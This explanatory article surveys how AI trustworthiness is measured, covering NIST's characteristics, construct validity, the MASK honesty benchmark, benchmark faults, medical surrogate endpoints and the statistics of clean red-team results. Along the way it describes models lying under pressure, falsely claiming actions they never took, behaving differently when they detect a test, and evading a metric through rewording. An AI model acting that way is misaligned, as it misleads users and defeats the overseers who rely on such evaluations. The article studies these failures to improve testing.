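# Measurable markers of trustworthiness in AI systems

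## What a trustworthiness marker is

A trustworthiness marker is a measurable quantity offered as evidence about whether people should rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Examples include the share of questions a medical chatbot gets wrong, a signal inside a model that rises when the model produces a false statement, and the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. People need markers because they cannot observe trustworthiness directly and have to infer it from outputs, logs or internal readings. Justifying that inference is most of the difficulty, and no marker so far is accepted as proof.

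### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude that one party takes towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of the other party. People rely on some untrustworthy systems and ignore some trustworthy ones. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would go on trusting it if someone quietly made the model worse. The paper calls trust "warranted" only if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. It proposes testing this by measuring how much users trust the model, handicapping the model, and measuring their trust again.

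A claim that a model is trustworthy is also incomplete unless it specifies the task, the user and the threat. People rarely trust each other completely; they trust each other to do particular things. The philosopher O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, speaks of judging people "in particular respects", and asks whether they are competent, honest and reliable. Jacovi and colleagues apply this idea to AI through a contract, meaning the behaviour that the user counts on in a given context. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with unusual features, although the task looks the same. The user matters because a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose that a patient would swallow. The threat matters because a bank's chatbot may behave well with ordinary customers but misbehave when someone spends an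 afternoon trying to trick it.

Many philosophers would object to the word "trustworthiness" here because they distinguish trust from mere reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but only trust can be betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones as saying, "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". For measurement, it is enough to define trustworthiness as the degree to which a system deserves reliance for a stated use. Motives can still matter under this definition, because a model that reports its errors only when it recognises a test can get the same test results as one that reports them everywhere, even though only the second deserves reliance after testing.

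In *Letting Go of the Numbers*, Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon University argues that trust is too complex, transient and personal to measure easily, but that a system's trustworthiness can be measured. She adds that an accuracy score reveals little about how well a system fits its users' needs. Her definition of trustworthiness includes users' awareness of what the system can do, so measuring it requires interviews as well as statistics.

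### Seven characteristics

Official guidance usually breaks trustworthiness into a list of characteristics. The main US list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics. The right-hand column below gives some of the choices a tester would still face.

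| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | What a tester still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps performing, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | The use, the period, and what counts as a failure |
| Safe | Under defined conditions the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The conditions, and how grave a harm has to be to count |
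| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected events, or degrades gracefully | The attackers, their access and their time |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs | Which information, and for whom |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means for its purpose | Whose understanding, and how to test it |
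| Privacy-enhanced | The system helps to protect autonomy, identity and dignity | Which data, and which inferences from them |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation addresses harmful bias and discrimination | Which groups, and which formal measure of fairness |

The last row shows that naming a characteristic does not settle how to measure it. Computer scientists have several formal measures of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, while another measure requires equal error rates. Jacovi and colleagues point out that each measure formalises a different aspect of fairness and that no solution satisfies all of them. Two honest testers can therefore measure the fairness of the same system and reach opposite verdicts.

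NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and warns of trade-offs. For example, privacy-protecting techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a good reason to distrust any single score that averages the seven characteristics. Another chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), lists the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the open problems. It adds that organisations can game or oversimplify metrics and that laboratory results may differ from risks in real use. The framework's measurement section, NIST's *Measure*, has users start with their most significant risks and document the characteristics that they will not or cannot measure.

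NIST's seven headings reflect its choices about what to include. The European Commission's guidelines also have seven headings, but two of them (human agency, and societal and environmental well-being) have no heading of their own in NIST's list. NIST is now revising its framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

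### The four parts of a marker

A number becomes a marker once someone can state four things about it:

1. the quantity observed;
2. the construct, which is the unobserved property that the quantity stands for;
3. the evidence that links the two;
4. the decision that the number informs.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer wants a language model to handle complaints. The model can issue refunds and cancel orders by sending commands to the retailer's software. The retailer's testers are particularly worried that the model will write "I have refunded your order" when no refund has gone through.

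The quantity measured is how often a model claims to have taken an action that the software's log doesn't show. Suppose testers stage 2,000 conversations, and in 1,200 of them the model says it has taken some action. The testers compare each statement with the log and find 18 with no matching action, a rate of 18/1,200, or 1.5%. Dividing by all 2,000 conversations would give 0.9%, but a model could then lower its rate by claiming fewer actions, without being any more truthful. The testers also need a rule for what counts as a match, such as whether a refund of the wrong amount does, and a record of the test conditions.

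**Construct.** "Accuracy about its own actions" is a better name for what this rate measures than "honesty". Suppose that in 12 of the 18 cases the refund software returned an error and the model misread it. The rate would then mostly reflect competence at reading error messages. The retailer may not care about the cause, since the customer is out of pocket either way, but it should care about the label. "Honesty" is a much broader construct and would invite conclusions about whether the model answers warranty questions honestly, which nobody has tested.

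**Evidence.** Jacovi and colleagues set out three assumptions behind any evaluation of this kind. The data must accurately represent the process they come from, that process must not change much over time, and the metric must represent the contract, so that a pass implies the ability to keep it. For the retailer, this means that the staged customers resemble real ones, who get angry, change their minds and mix two languages; that nobody rewrites the refund software soon after the test; and that a mismatch with the log is what a customer would call a false claim. The testers can check some of this by reading a sample of live conversations. They can also make the model worse on purpose, as Jacovi and colleagues propose, and see whether the mismatch rate rises. Researchers discuss these questions in terms of construct validity, the extent to which a measurement reflects the construct it claims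 to measure, and predictive validity, the extent to which it forecasts behaviour outside the test.

Whether a 1.5% rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used. If the model made 40,000 such statements a month and the test rate held, 600 of them would be false. The retailer might accept that if it added an automatic check that blocks any statement the log does not support. A hospital that used the same model to confirm medication orders could not accept it. It would also help to compare the rate with how often the retailer's own staff promise a refund and forget to issue it. NIST advises using such a baseline for systems that replace human work.

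### Models, flaws and detectors

The retailer's assistant would probably run on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on a broad body of data and others adapt to many uses. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, whose values are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every word. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. It changes the weights, so a marker that testers recorded before fine-tuning describes a model that, strictly speaking, the company no longer runs.

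Testers also distinguish between capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it, and propensity, which is how often it tends to do something in given conditions. Any competent language model is capable of writing a false refund message, since a user can ask for one in a short story. The retailer's 1.5% is a measure of propensity. One clear success establishes a capability, but measuring a propensity requires counting how often the behavior occurs under realistic conditions, and the result changes with those conditions.

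To test a detector, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They often create these by training a model to have a specific flaw. Such a model is called a model organism, a term from biology, where laboratories breed mice with a particular disease. The retailer could fine-tune a copy of its assistant to announce refunds it never issued, then see whether a detector can distinguish the copy from the original. Success on the copy would not show that the detector can catch flaws that arise by accident, since those may differ from planted ones.

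A detector typically gives each case a score, and its user picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags, and it depends on the threshold. A second common figure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

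AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of a positive case, such as a false claim, and s⁻ is the score of a negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector scores three false claims at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four true ones at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The false claim scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs of one false and one true claim, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three false claims and wrongly flags one of the four true ones, a false positive rate of 25%. With a threshold of 0.65, it catches the same two and wrongly flags none.

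Neither figure measures what share of alarms are real, because that also depends on how rare the flaw is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a false claim. A detector that catches 90 of them, with a false positive rate of 1%, also flags 999 of the other 99,900, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

### Where markers come from

Markers draw on four sources of evidence. The oldest and most direct is behaviour. Testers give the model tasks and count what it does. The retailer's rate is a marker of this kind. These markers miss any behaviour that the tests do not bring out.

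Testers can also look at a model's internal activity. They might train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, to detect when the assistant states something that the network represents as false. If that worked, it could distinguish the misread error message from the refund that the model never attempted, two cases that look alike to the customer.

A third kind of evidence is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. A line such as "the refund failed, but I will confirm it anyway" would settle the retailer's question, provided that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and colleagues show why this condition matters. They distinguish extrinsic trust, which rests on observed behaviour, from intrinsic trust, which rests on the system's reasoning. They grant intrinsic trust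 only where the user understands the model's true reasoning process, rather than just a plausible story about it, and finds it acceptable.

The remaining source is resistance to attack or tampering. An attacker might pose as a store manager and order the assistant to refund a stranger's purchase, or fine-tune the safeguards away if they have access to the weights. The usual marker is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under a stated procedure and scoring rule. Unlike with the other kinds of evidence, an opponent chooses the inputs, so a low rate depends as much on the attackers' skill and budget as on the model.

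### An immature science

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, opens with the statement that "we lack a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy". It compares the development of the most advanced models to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good properties emerge. It attributes part of the problem to the fact that many different solutions can satisfy a training objective on familiar inputs, and the model may settle on one that fails on unfamiliar ones. A model can therefore score well on familiar inputs whether or not it will fail on unfamiliar ones.

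Schmidt Sciences wants evaluations that measure the intended property, predict behaviour in deployment and stay informative after developers start optimising against them. It lists several basic questions as open. How can a tester estimate the probability of a failure too rare to show up in any finite test? When do models behave differently because they are being evaluated? What evidence would justify relying on a lie detector in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), and what would refute the claim? Its companion page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, describes many existing tests as "brittle, highly correlated, or easy to 'train to'". When tests are highly correlated, passing ten may provide little more information than passing one.

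The agenda accompanies a call for grant proposals, and a funder has a reason to emphasize unsolved problems. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support. It reviews the proceedings of two conferences on the ethics of AI, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). From 235 papers that contain the word "trustworthiness", it selects the 43 that contributed to understanding it. It separates actual trustworthiness, the true value of a property that nobody observes directly, from perceived trustworthiness, the result of a person's assessment. It argues that the field confuses measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some papers use rating scales or count how often participants follow the system's answer, both of which measure what people think of a system. Others report technical scores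 such as precision. The relationship between the two remains theoretically underdeveloped, according to the review.

Explicit verification or validation was even rarer, and Mehrotra and colleagues found none in 34 of the 43 papers. Five of the other nine checked by surveying people. Transparency came up in 21 papers, but robustness and security came up in only four each, and safety and reliability in three each. These counts come only from two ethics conferences and a keyword search. Engineers who measure attack success rates or train probes mostly publish elsewhere and may never use the word "trustworthiness", so the figures do not show that four-fifths of all work on markers lacks validation.

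Mehrotra and colleagues make two other points in the review that apply well beyond those conferences. They note that no ground truth exists for how much trustworthiness a given performance or explainability score represents, so any composite score depends on its designer's weighting. They also doubt that companies will volunteer unflattering markers, because a provider whose customers overrate its product would lose sales by publishing them.

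## Whether a marker measures the property it names

The retailer's testers had good reason not to call their refund count a measure of honesty. Psychologists had the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality, because nobody can compare a person's score with the person's actual extraversion. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) gave what became the standard answer, which is that a tester has to start with a theory of the construct: what should raise it, what it should lead to, and which other measurements should or should not rise with it. If one of these predictions fails, either the test or the theory may be at fault, so the case for a test builds up over many studies. That case supports only a particular interpretation of the score, since a quiz on capital cities may measure geographical knowledge well but be useless for measuring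 honesty.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes several kinds of evidence that psychologists use to check whether a test measures what it is meant to, and applies them to language models. Content evidence shows whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the construct, the property being measured. Convergent evidence shows whether the results agree with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows whether they avoid agreeing closely with measures of different constructs. Predictive evidence shows whether they forecast what happens later, outside the test.

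All of these presuppose reliability, meaning that a repeat of the measurement gives much the same result. Noise limits how closely a score can agree with anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the marker × reliability of the outcome measure)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, their observed correlation would be only about 0.63 even if the underlying properties were perfectly correlated. But a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, as the quiz on capitals could even if it gave a model the same score every week for a year.

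### Honesty and factual accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that developers often treat factual accuracy as honesty. One of their examples is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which in 2023 defined its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". Such a test mostly measures knowledge. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and an accuracy score doesn't show what the model believes.

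MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) distinguishes the truth from what a model believes and what it states. Each of its 1,500 cases concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Testers give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic task that creates a reason to say something false. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers to these questions are consistent, MASK counts them as the model's belief. Otherwise, it treats the model as having no belief on the matter. Another language model then extracts the value given in each answer, and a program compares the values. MASK counts a statement that differs from the model's belief as a lie, and a belief that differs from the truth as an error.

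A factual quiz can give a dishonest model a higher score than an honest one. Suppose the correct rate is 11.4%. One model gives that figure when asked neutrally but lies in a press statement, writing that the rate was below 5%. A second model mistakenly gives 14% when asked neutrally and honestly repeats that figure under pressure. The quiz would score the first model higher.

The two scores also followed opposite trends across 27 real models. Accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.873, on a scale from −1 to 1), while the honesty score fell (−0.599). Lying rates for ten leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but the opposite trends are good discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that the two scores measure different properties.

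The scoring rule may explain part of the fall in honesty, however. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and a model without a consistent belief cannot lie under MASK's definition. Smaller models have consistent beliefs less often, so some of their apparent honesty may be confusion. Evasive answers don't count as lies either. A safer measure is the lying rate among only the cases with a consistent belief, which Ren and colleagues use when they compare lying with the models' stated preferences.

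MASK tests several kinds of pressure to lie but misses other forms of dishonesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists its six kinds of pressure prompt: well-known facts, facts supplied privately in the instructions, sticking to an earlier falsehood, made-up statistics, drafts that already contain falsehoods, and requests for disinformation. MASK leaves out lies of omission by design, so a model that kept quiet about a product's defect would not lose points. It also has no record like the retailer's refund log that testers could use to check a model's claims about its own actions. And a model that writes disinformation at a user's request may be deceiving the public, but it isn't deceiving the user. I would call that obedience to a bad request at least as much as dishonesty, and I think testers should report it separately.

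For convergent evidence, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been true. Excluding evasive answers, its responses matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is encouraging but limited, because both measurements rely on asking the same model questions in text. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who introduced the terms convergent and discriminant validation in 1959, wanted agreement between different methods because similar methods can share an error. Agreement with software logs or with a signal in the model's activations would be more persuasive. Human labels on 150 sampled cases agreed with the automated pipeline 86.4% of the time, but this checks the scoring rather than the construct.

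The MASK paper lacks predictive evidence because it does not examine whether models with high scores tell fewer lies to real customers. Testers would have to find that out in live use or approximate it by simulating deployment.

### Common faults in benchmarks

Despite these gaps, MASK is more careful than most benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences, each introducing a language model benchmark. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions) often had contested definitions, for targets such as "harmlessness".

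Many benchmark designers also chose their test items for convenience. 12.3% of the papers relied entirely on easily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required a specific output format, so a model can fail for getting the format wrong.

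The review's eight recommendations are to define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, sample tasks representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether test items have leaked into training data, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the measure is valid. Error analysis probably takes the least work for a marker already in use. By analysing the errors, the retailer would learn that 12 of its 18 false refund claims came from misread error messages.

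Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers for the review had moderate agreement (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe another problem with benchmarks, saturation, in which the best models' scores are so close that small differences mean little. They cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

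### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score may simply reflect how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this across dozens of models. They took each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models. They used this combination, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models, as a general capability score. They calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark and treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

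Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. The study's title, "Safetywashing", refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

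A marker that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models misread fewer error messages, the retailer's customers benefit, whatever the cause. The correlation matters when a developer claims that a safety technique produced the improvement, or when a buyer hopes the marker will add information to the capability scores they already have. A low correlation is not enough to show that a marker is good, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with capability. Discriminant evidence therefore needs to be accompanied by convergent evidence.

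These correlations were also measured on a particular generation of models and may not hold for later ones. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more of the misconceptions, but even larger ones later did better. MASK, which came out eight months after *Safetywashing* from an overlapping team, shows that a safety score can fall as models scale up. A correlation with capability therefore needs to be recalculated on today's models before it is cited as evidence about them.

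Checking pairs of scores becomes unwieldy as their number grows. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, instead estimates the underlying capabilities from many scores at once. The starting point is a standard model from psychology:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of test scores, f is a shorter list of unobserved capabilities, L records how strongly each test depends on each capability, and e is error specific to each test. Two honesty tests that depend strongly on the same capability would be convergent evidence, and a trivia quiz that depends on it only weakly would be discriminant evidence. Kearns adds the model's size, so that each capability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of weights. The scores then follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing.

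Kearns fitted this "structured capabilities model" to the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. An ordinary linear version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance and which Kearns interprets as a stand-in for model size. The structured model split the variance more evenly, with its three largest factors accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the more even split may be due more to the curve than to the information about size.

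The other results were also mixed. Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity, but worsened the measures of absolute fit. When Kearns held out one puzzle set at a time and predicted the scores of the best-performing models on it, the structured model beat a rival method on 12 of the 19 sets. Its average squared error was 1.156 against the rival's 1.473, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.637). None of the puzzles concerns safety, so the thesis has not yet tested any honesty markers, though its method could be used to test a family of them.

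### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. One item in the TrustLLM benchmark casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers reveal little about the safety of agents, which are language models inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model information and tools and carries out its commands.

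To get from the answers to an agent's safety, a tester has to assume that they carry over to the model's behaviour inside a scaffold, and that this behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the scaffold and describe four differences:

- A questionnaire states the morally important fact outright, while an agent may have to pick it out of hundreds of messages and files.
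- A questionnaire usually offers a few set answers, while an agent builds long sequences of actions, each of which may look harmless.
- An agent responds to feedback over many steps, while a questionnaire usually ends after one reply.
- The scaffold adds planning and memory, which change how the model reaches a decision.

The paper's best evidence is that models often carry out harmful requests as agents after refusing them in chat, even when nobody has tried to trick them. The paper also cites a study in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Some of its other evidence is weaker. One scaffold raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this gain in capability is only indirect evidence about propensity. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

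If the retailer asked its assistant whether it would tell a customer that a refund had failed, almost any current model would say yes. MASK tests behaviour more directly than this question does, because the model has to write the false statement itself, but it still uses only text. The comparison with the refund log is more direct still, because the assistant actually issues commands and receives errors.

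Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a valid test of an agent's propensities should place the agent in realistic environments with genuine opportunities to misbehave, while testers monitor it and prevent actual harm. The test has to cover the scaffolds and situations that matter, because companies other than the developer will build their own scaffolds. Researchers should also check the test on model organisms with the flaw in question. If it catches them often enough, researchers can reject the hypothesis that it misses the flaw entirely. They should add naturally occurring cases, including models known to behave well, since a test that flagged every model would also catch every model organism. Even then, an agent that recognises the test could pass it and misbehave elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in ordinary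 chat.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has long relied on markers, and one of its failures shows how misleading a plausible marker can be. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the irregular beats, so many doctors prescribed them, expecting them to save lives.

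The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. Its investigators first gave patients a drug and then randomised only those whose irregular beats it had suppressed, so the drug was already known to improve the marker in every patient randomised. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular beats predicted death in untreated patients, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and suppressing the beats did not make patients safer.

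An AI marker can fail in the same way. Suppose the retailer retrains its assistant, and the rate of false refund claims in staged conversations falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. The retailer then randomly assigns live customers to the old or the new version and finds that 1.6% of those using the old version leave expecting a refund that never comes, compared with 2.4% of those using the new one. The new version has replaced "I have refunded your order" with "your refund should be with you soon", which the testers' matching rule does not count as a claim of action.

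To pass the test that irregular heartbeats failed, a marker would need more than a correlation with good behaviour across existing models. Someone would have to change the marker through training, measure an outcome in real use that does not depend on the marker's own scoring rule, and show that the outcome improved as well. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in 1989, which requires the marker to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome:

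P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

By this standard, once the retailer knows an assistant's false-claim rate, knowing how the assistant was trained should not improve its forecast of how many customers will be misled. An easier standard to meet uses evidence from many interventions. If twenty different training changes had moved the marker by different amounts, and larger improvements in the marker had gone with larger falls in real failures, a developer would have some reason to trust the marker when judging a twenty-first change.

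The comparison with cardiology is imperfect, and some of the differences favour AI. Researchers can run identical copies of a model under different conditions thousands of times, which no cardiologist can do with a patient. They can also plant a flaw in a model. Other differences make AI markers harder to validate. People disagree about what counts as a dishonest answer, whereas deaths are easy to count, and researchers cannot wait for a catastrophe to validate a marker. Unlike a heart, a model may also detect that it is being tested, and developers can train it against the marker that others use to judge it.

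Stability may be the hardest difference to deal with. CAST's findings about flecainide remained useful because human hearts stayed much the same. Kearns notes that the population of language models changes quickly, and that companies may release only the models that did well in their internal tests. A marker that predicted failures in last year's models therefore needs new evidence when developers change how they train the next ones.

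## How much a test of a given size can show

Even a marker that measures the right property is based on a limited number of trials. Suppose the retailer corrects the way its assistant reads error messages, repeats the test and finds no false refund claims. The assistant may have stopped making them, or it may still make them too rarely to have appeared in the test. The number of trials determines how common the failure could still be.

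### A test with no failures

Suppose a model fails at rate p and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The table applies the result to the retailer's 40,000 statements a month.

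| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | False statements a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.12, or one every eight months |

The bound is the highest failure rate that remains plausible, since a higher one would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate may be far lower. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication use the same rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

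*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule because its pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose a refund takes ten steps and testers try each step 300 times without a failure. Adding the ten 1% bounds gives a bound of 10% for the whole process. But if the ten failure rates added up to 10%, the testers should have seen about 30 failures in their 3,000 trials. Applying the 5% criterion to all the trials together gives a bound of about 1% on the sum.

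Testers also have to decide which trials count. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found no sabotage by four models working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research. A model that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it, so a bound on the sabotage rate during accepted work should exclude refusals from n.

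### Standard errors and related prompts

When a test does find failures, the usual measure of its precision is the standard error. For an observed failure rate p from n independent trials, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. The retailer's original rate of 18 in 1,200 has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 0.8% to 2.2%, or 325 to 875 false statements a month. When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero however small the test, so a clean result needs the 3/n bound instead.

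Both formulas assume independent trials, but a model that fails on one prompt is more likely to fail on similar ones. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scripts and ran each with ten different customer names. If the name never affected the result, the 300 conversations would be worth only 30 trials, and a clean result would bound the failure rate at about 10% instead of 1%. Most cases are less extreme. A standard approximation is:

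effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces 300 prompts in groups of ten to about 158 effective trials. In a clean test, every result is the same, so the data contain no information about ρ. The testers would have to take it from an earlier test or assume a value.

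Miller measured how much related questions reduce the precision of real benchmarks by computing "clustered" standard errors, which account for those relationships. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of independent trials, the questions gave about as much precision as a thousand independent ones. The ratio of clustered to ordinary error was 1.88 for a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages and 1.10 for another reading test. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now does the calculation.

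Asking each question several times reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which questions the testers happened to pick. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance in the average score. Testers who counted every repeated answer as a new trial would overstate their precision.

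### What a clean result does to the odds

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result from a red-team evaluation, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, should change anyone's opinion of a model. An upper bound does not show this. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so the main results are easy to check by hand.

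Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model has an elevated failure rate p₁, or it has an acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a smaller ratio is stronger evidence of safety. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, a tester needs:

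n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

Suppose the elevated failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. A model with the elevated rate would pass 138 prompts without a failure about 25% of the time (0.99¹³⁸), and a model with the acceptable rate about 50% of the time (0.995¹³⁸). Passing all 138 prompts therefore halves the odds that a model has the elevated rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the elevated rate at one in three.

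With an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, a clean result is likely either way, even on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. Its chance is 59.4% at the elevated rate (0.999⁵²⁰) and 77.1% at the acceptable one (0.9995⁵²⁰), a ratio of 0.77. The same person would lower their probability that the rate is elevated only from 50% to about 44%. Halving the odds would take 1,386 clean prompts.

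Higher stakes call for a smaller τ. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds of elevated risk and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should want those odds to fall to 1 in 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

These figures depend on setting the acceptable failure rate at half the elevated one, which Kaur does because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. If the alternative were a model that almost never fails, 69 clean prompts rather than 138 would halve the odds that the model fails at the elevated rate of 1%. A developer who reports a likelihood ratio therefore has to state both rates. In practice, the true rate could also fall anywhere in a range, not just at one of these two values.

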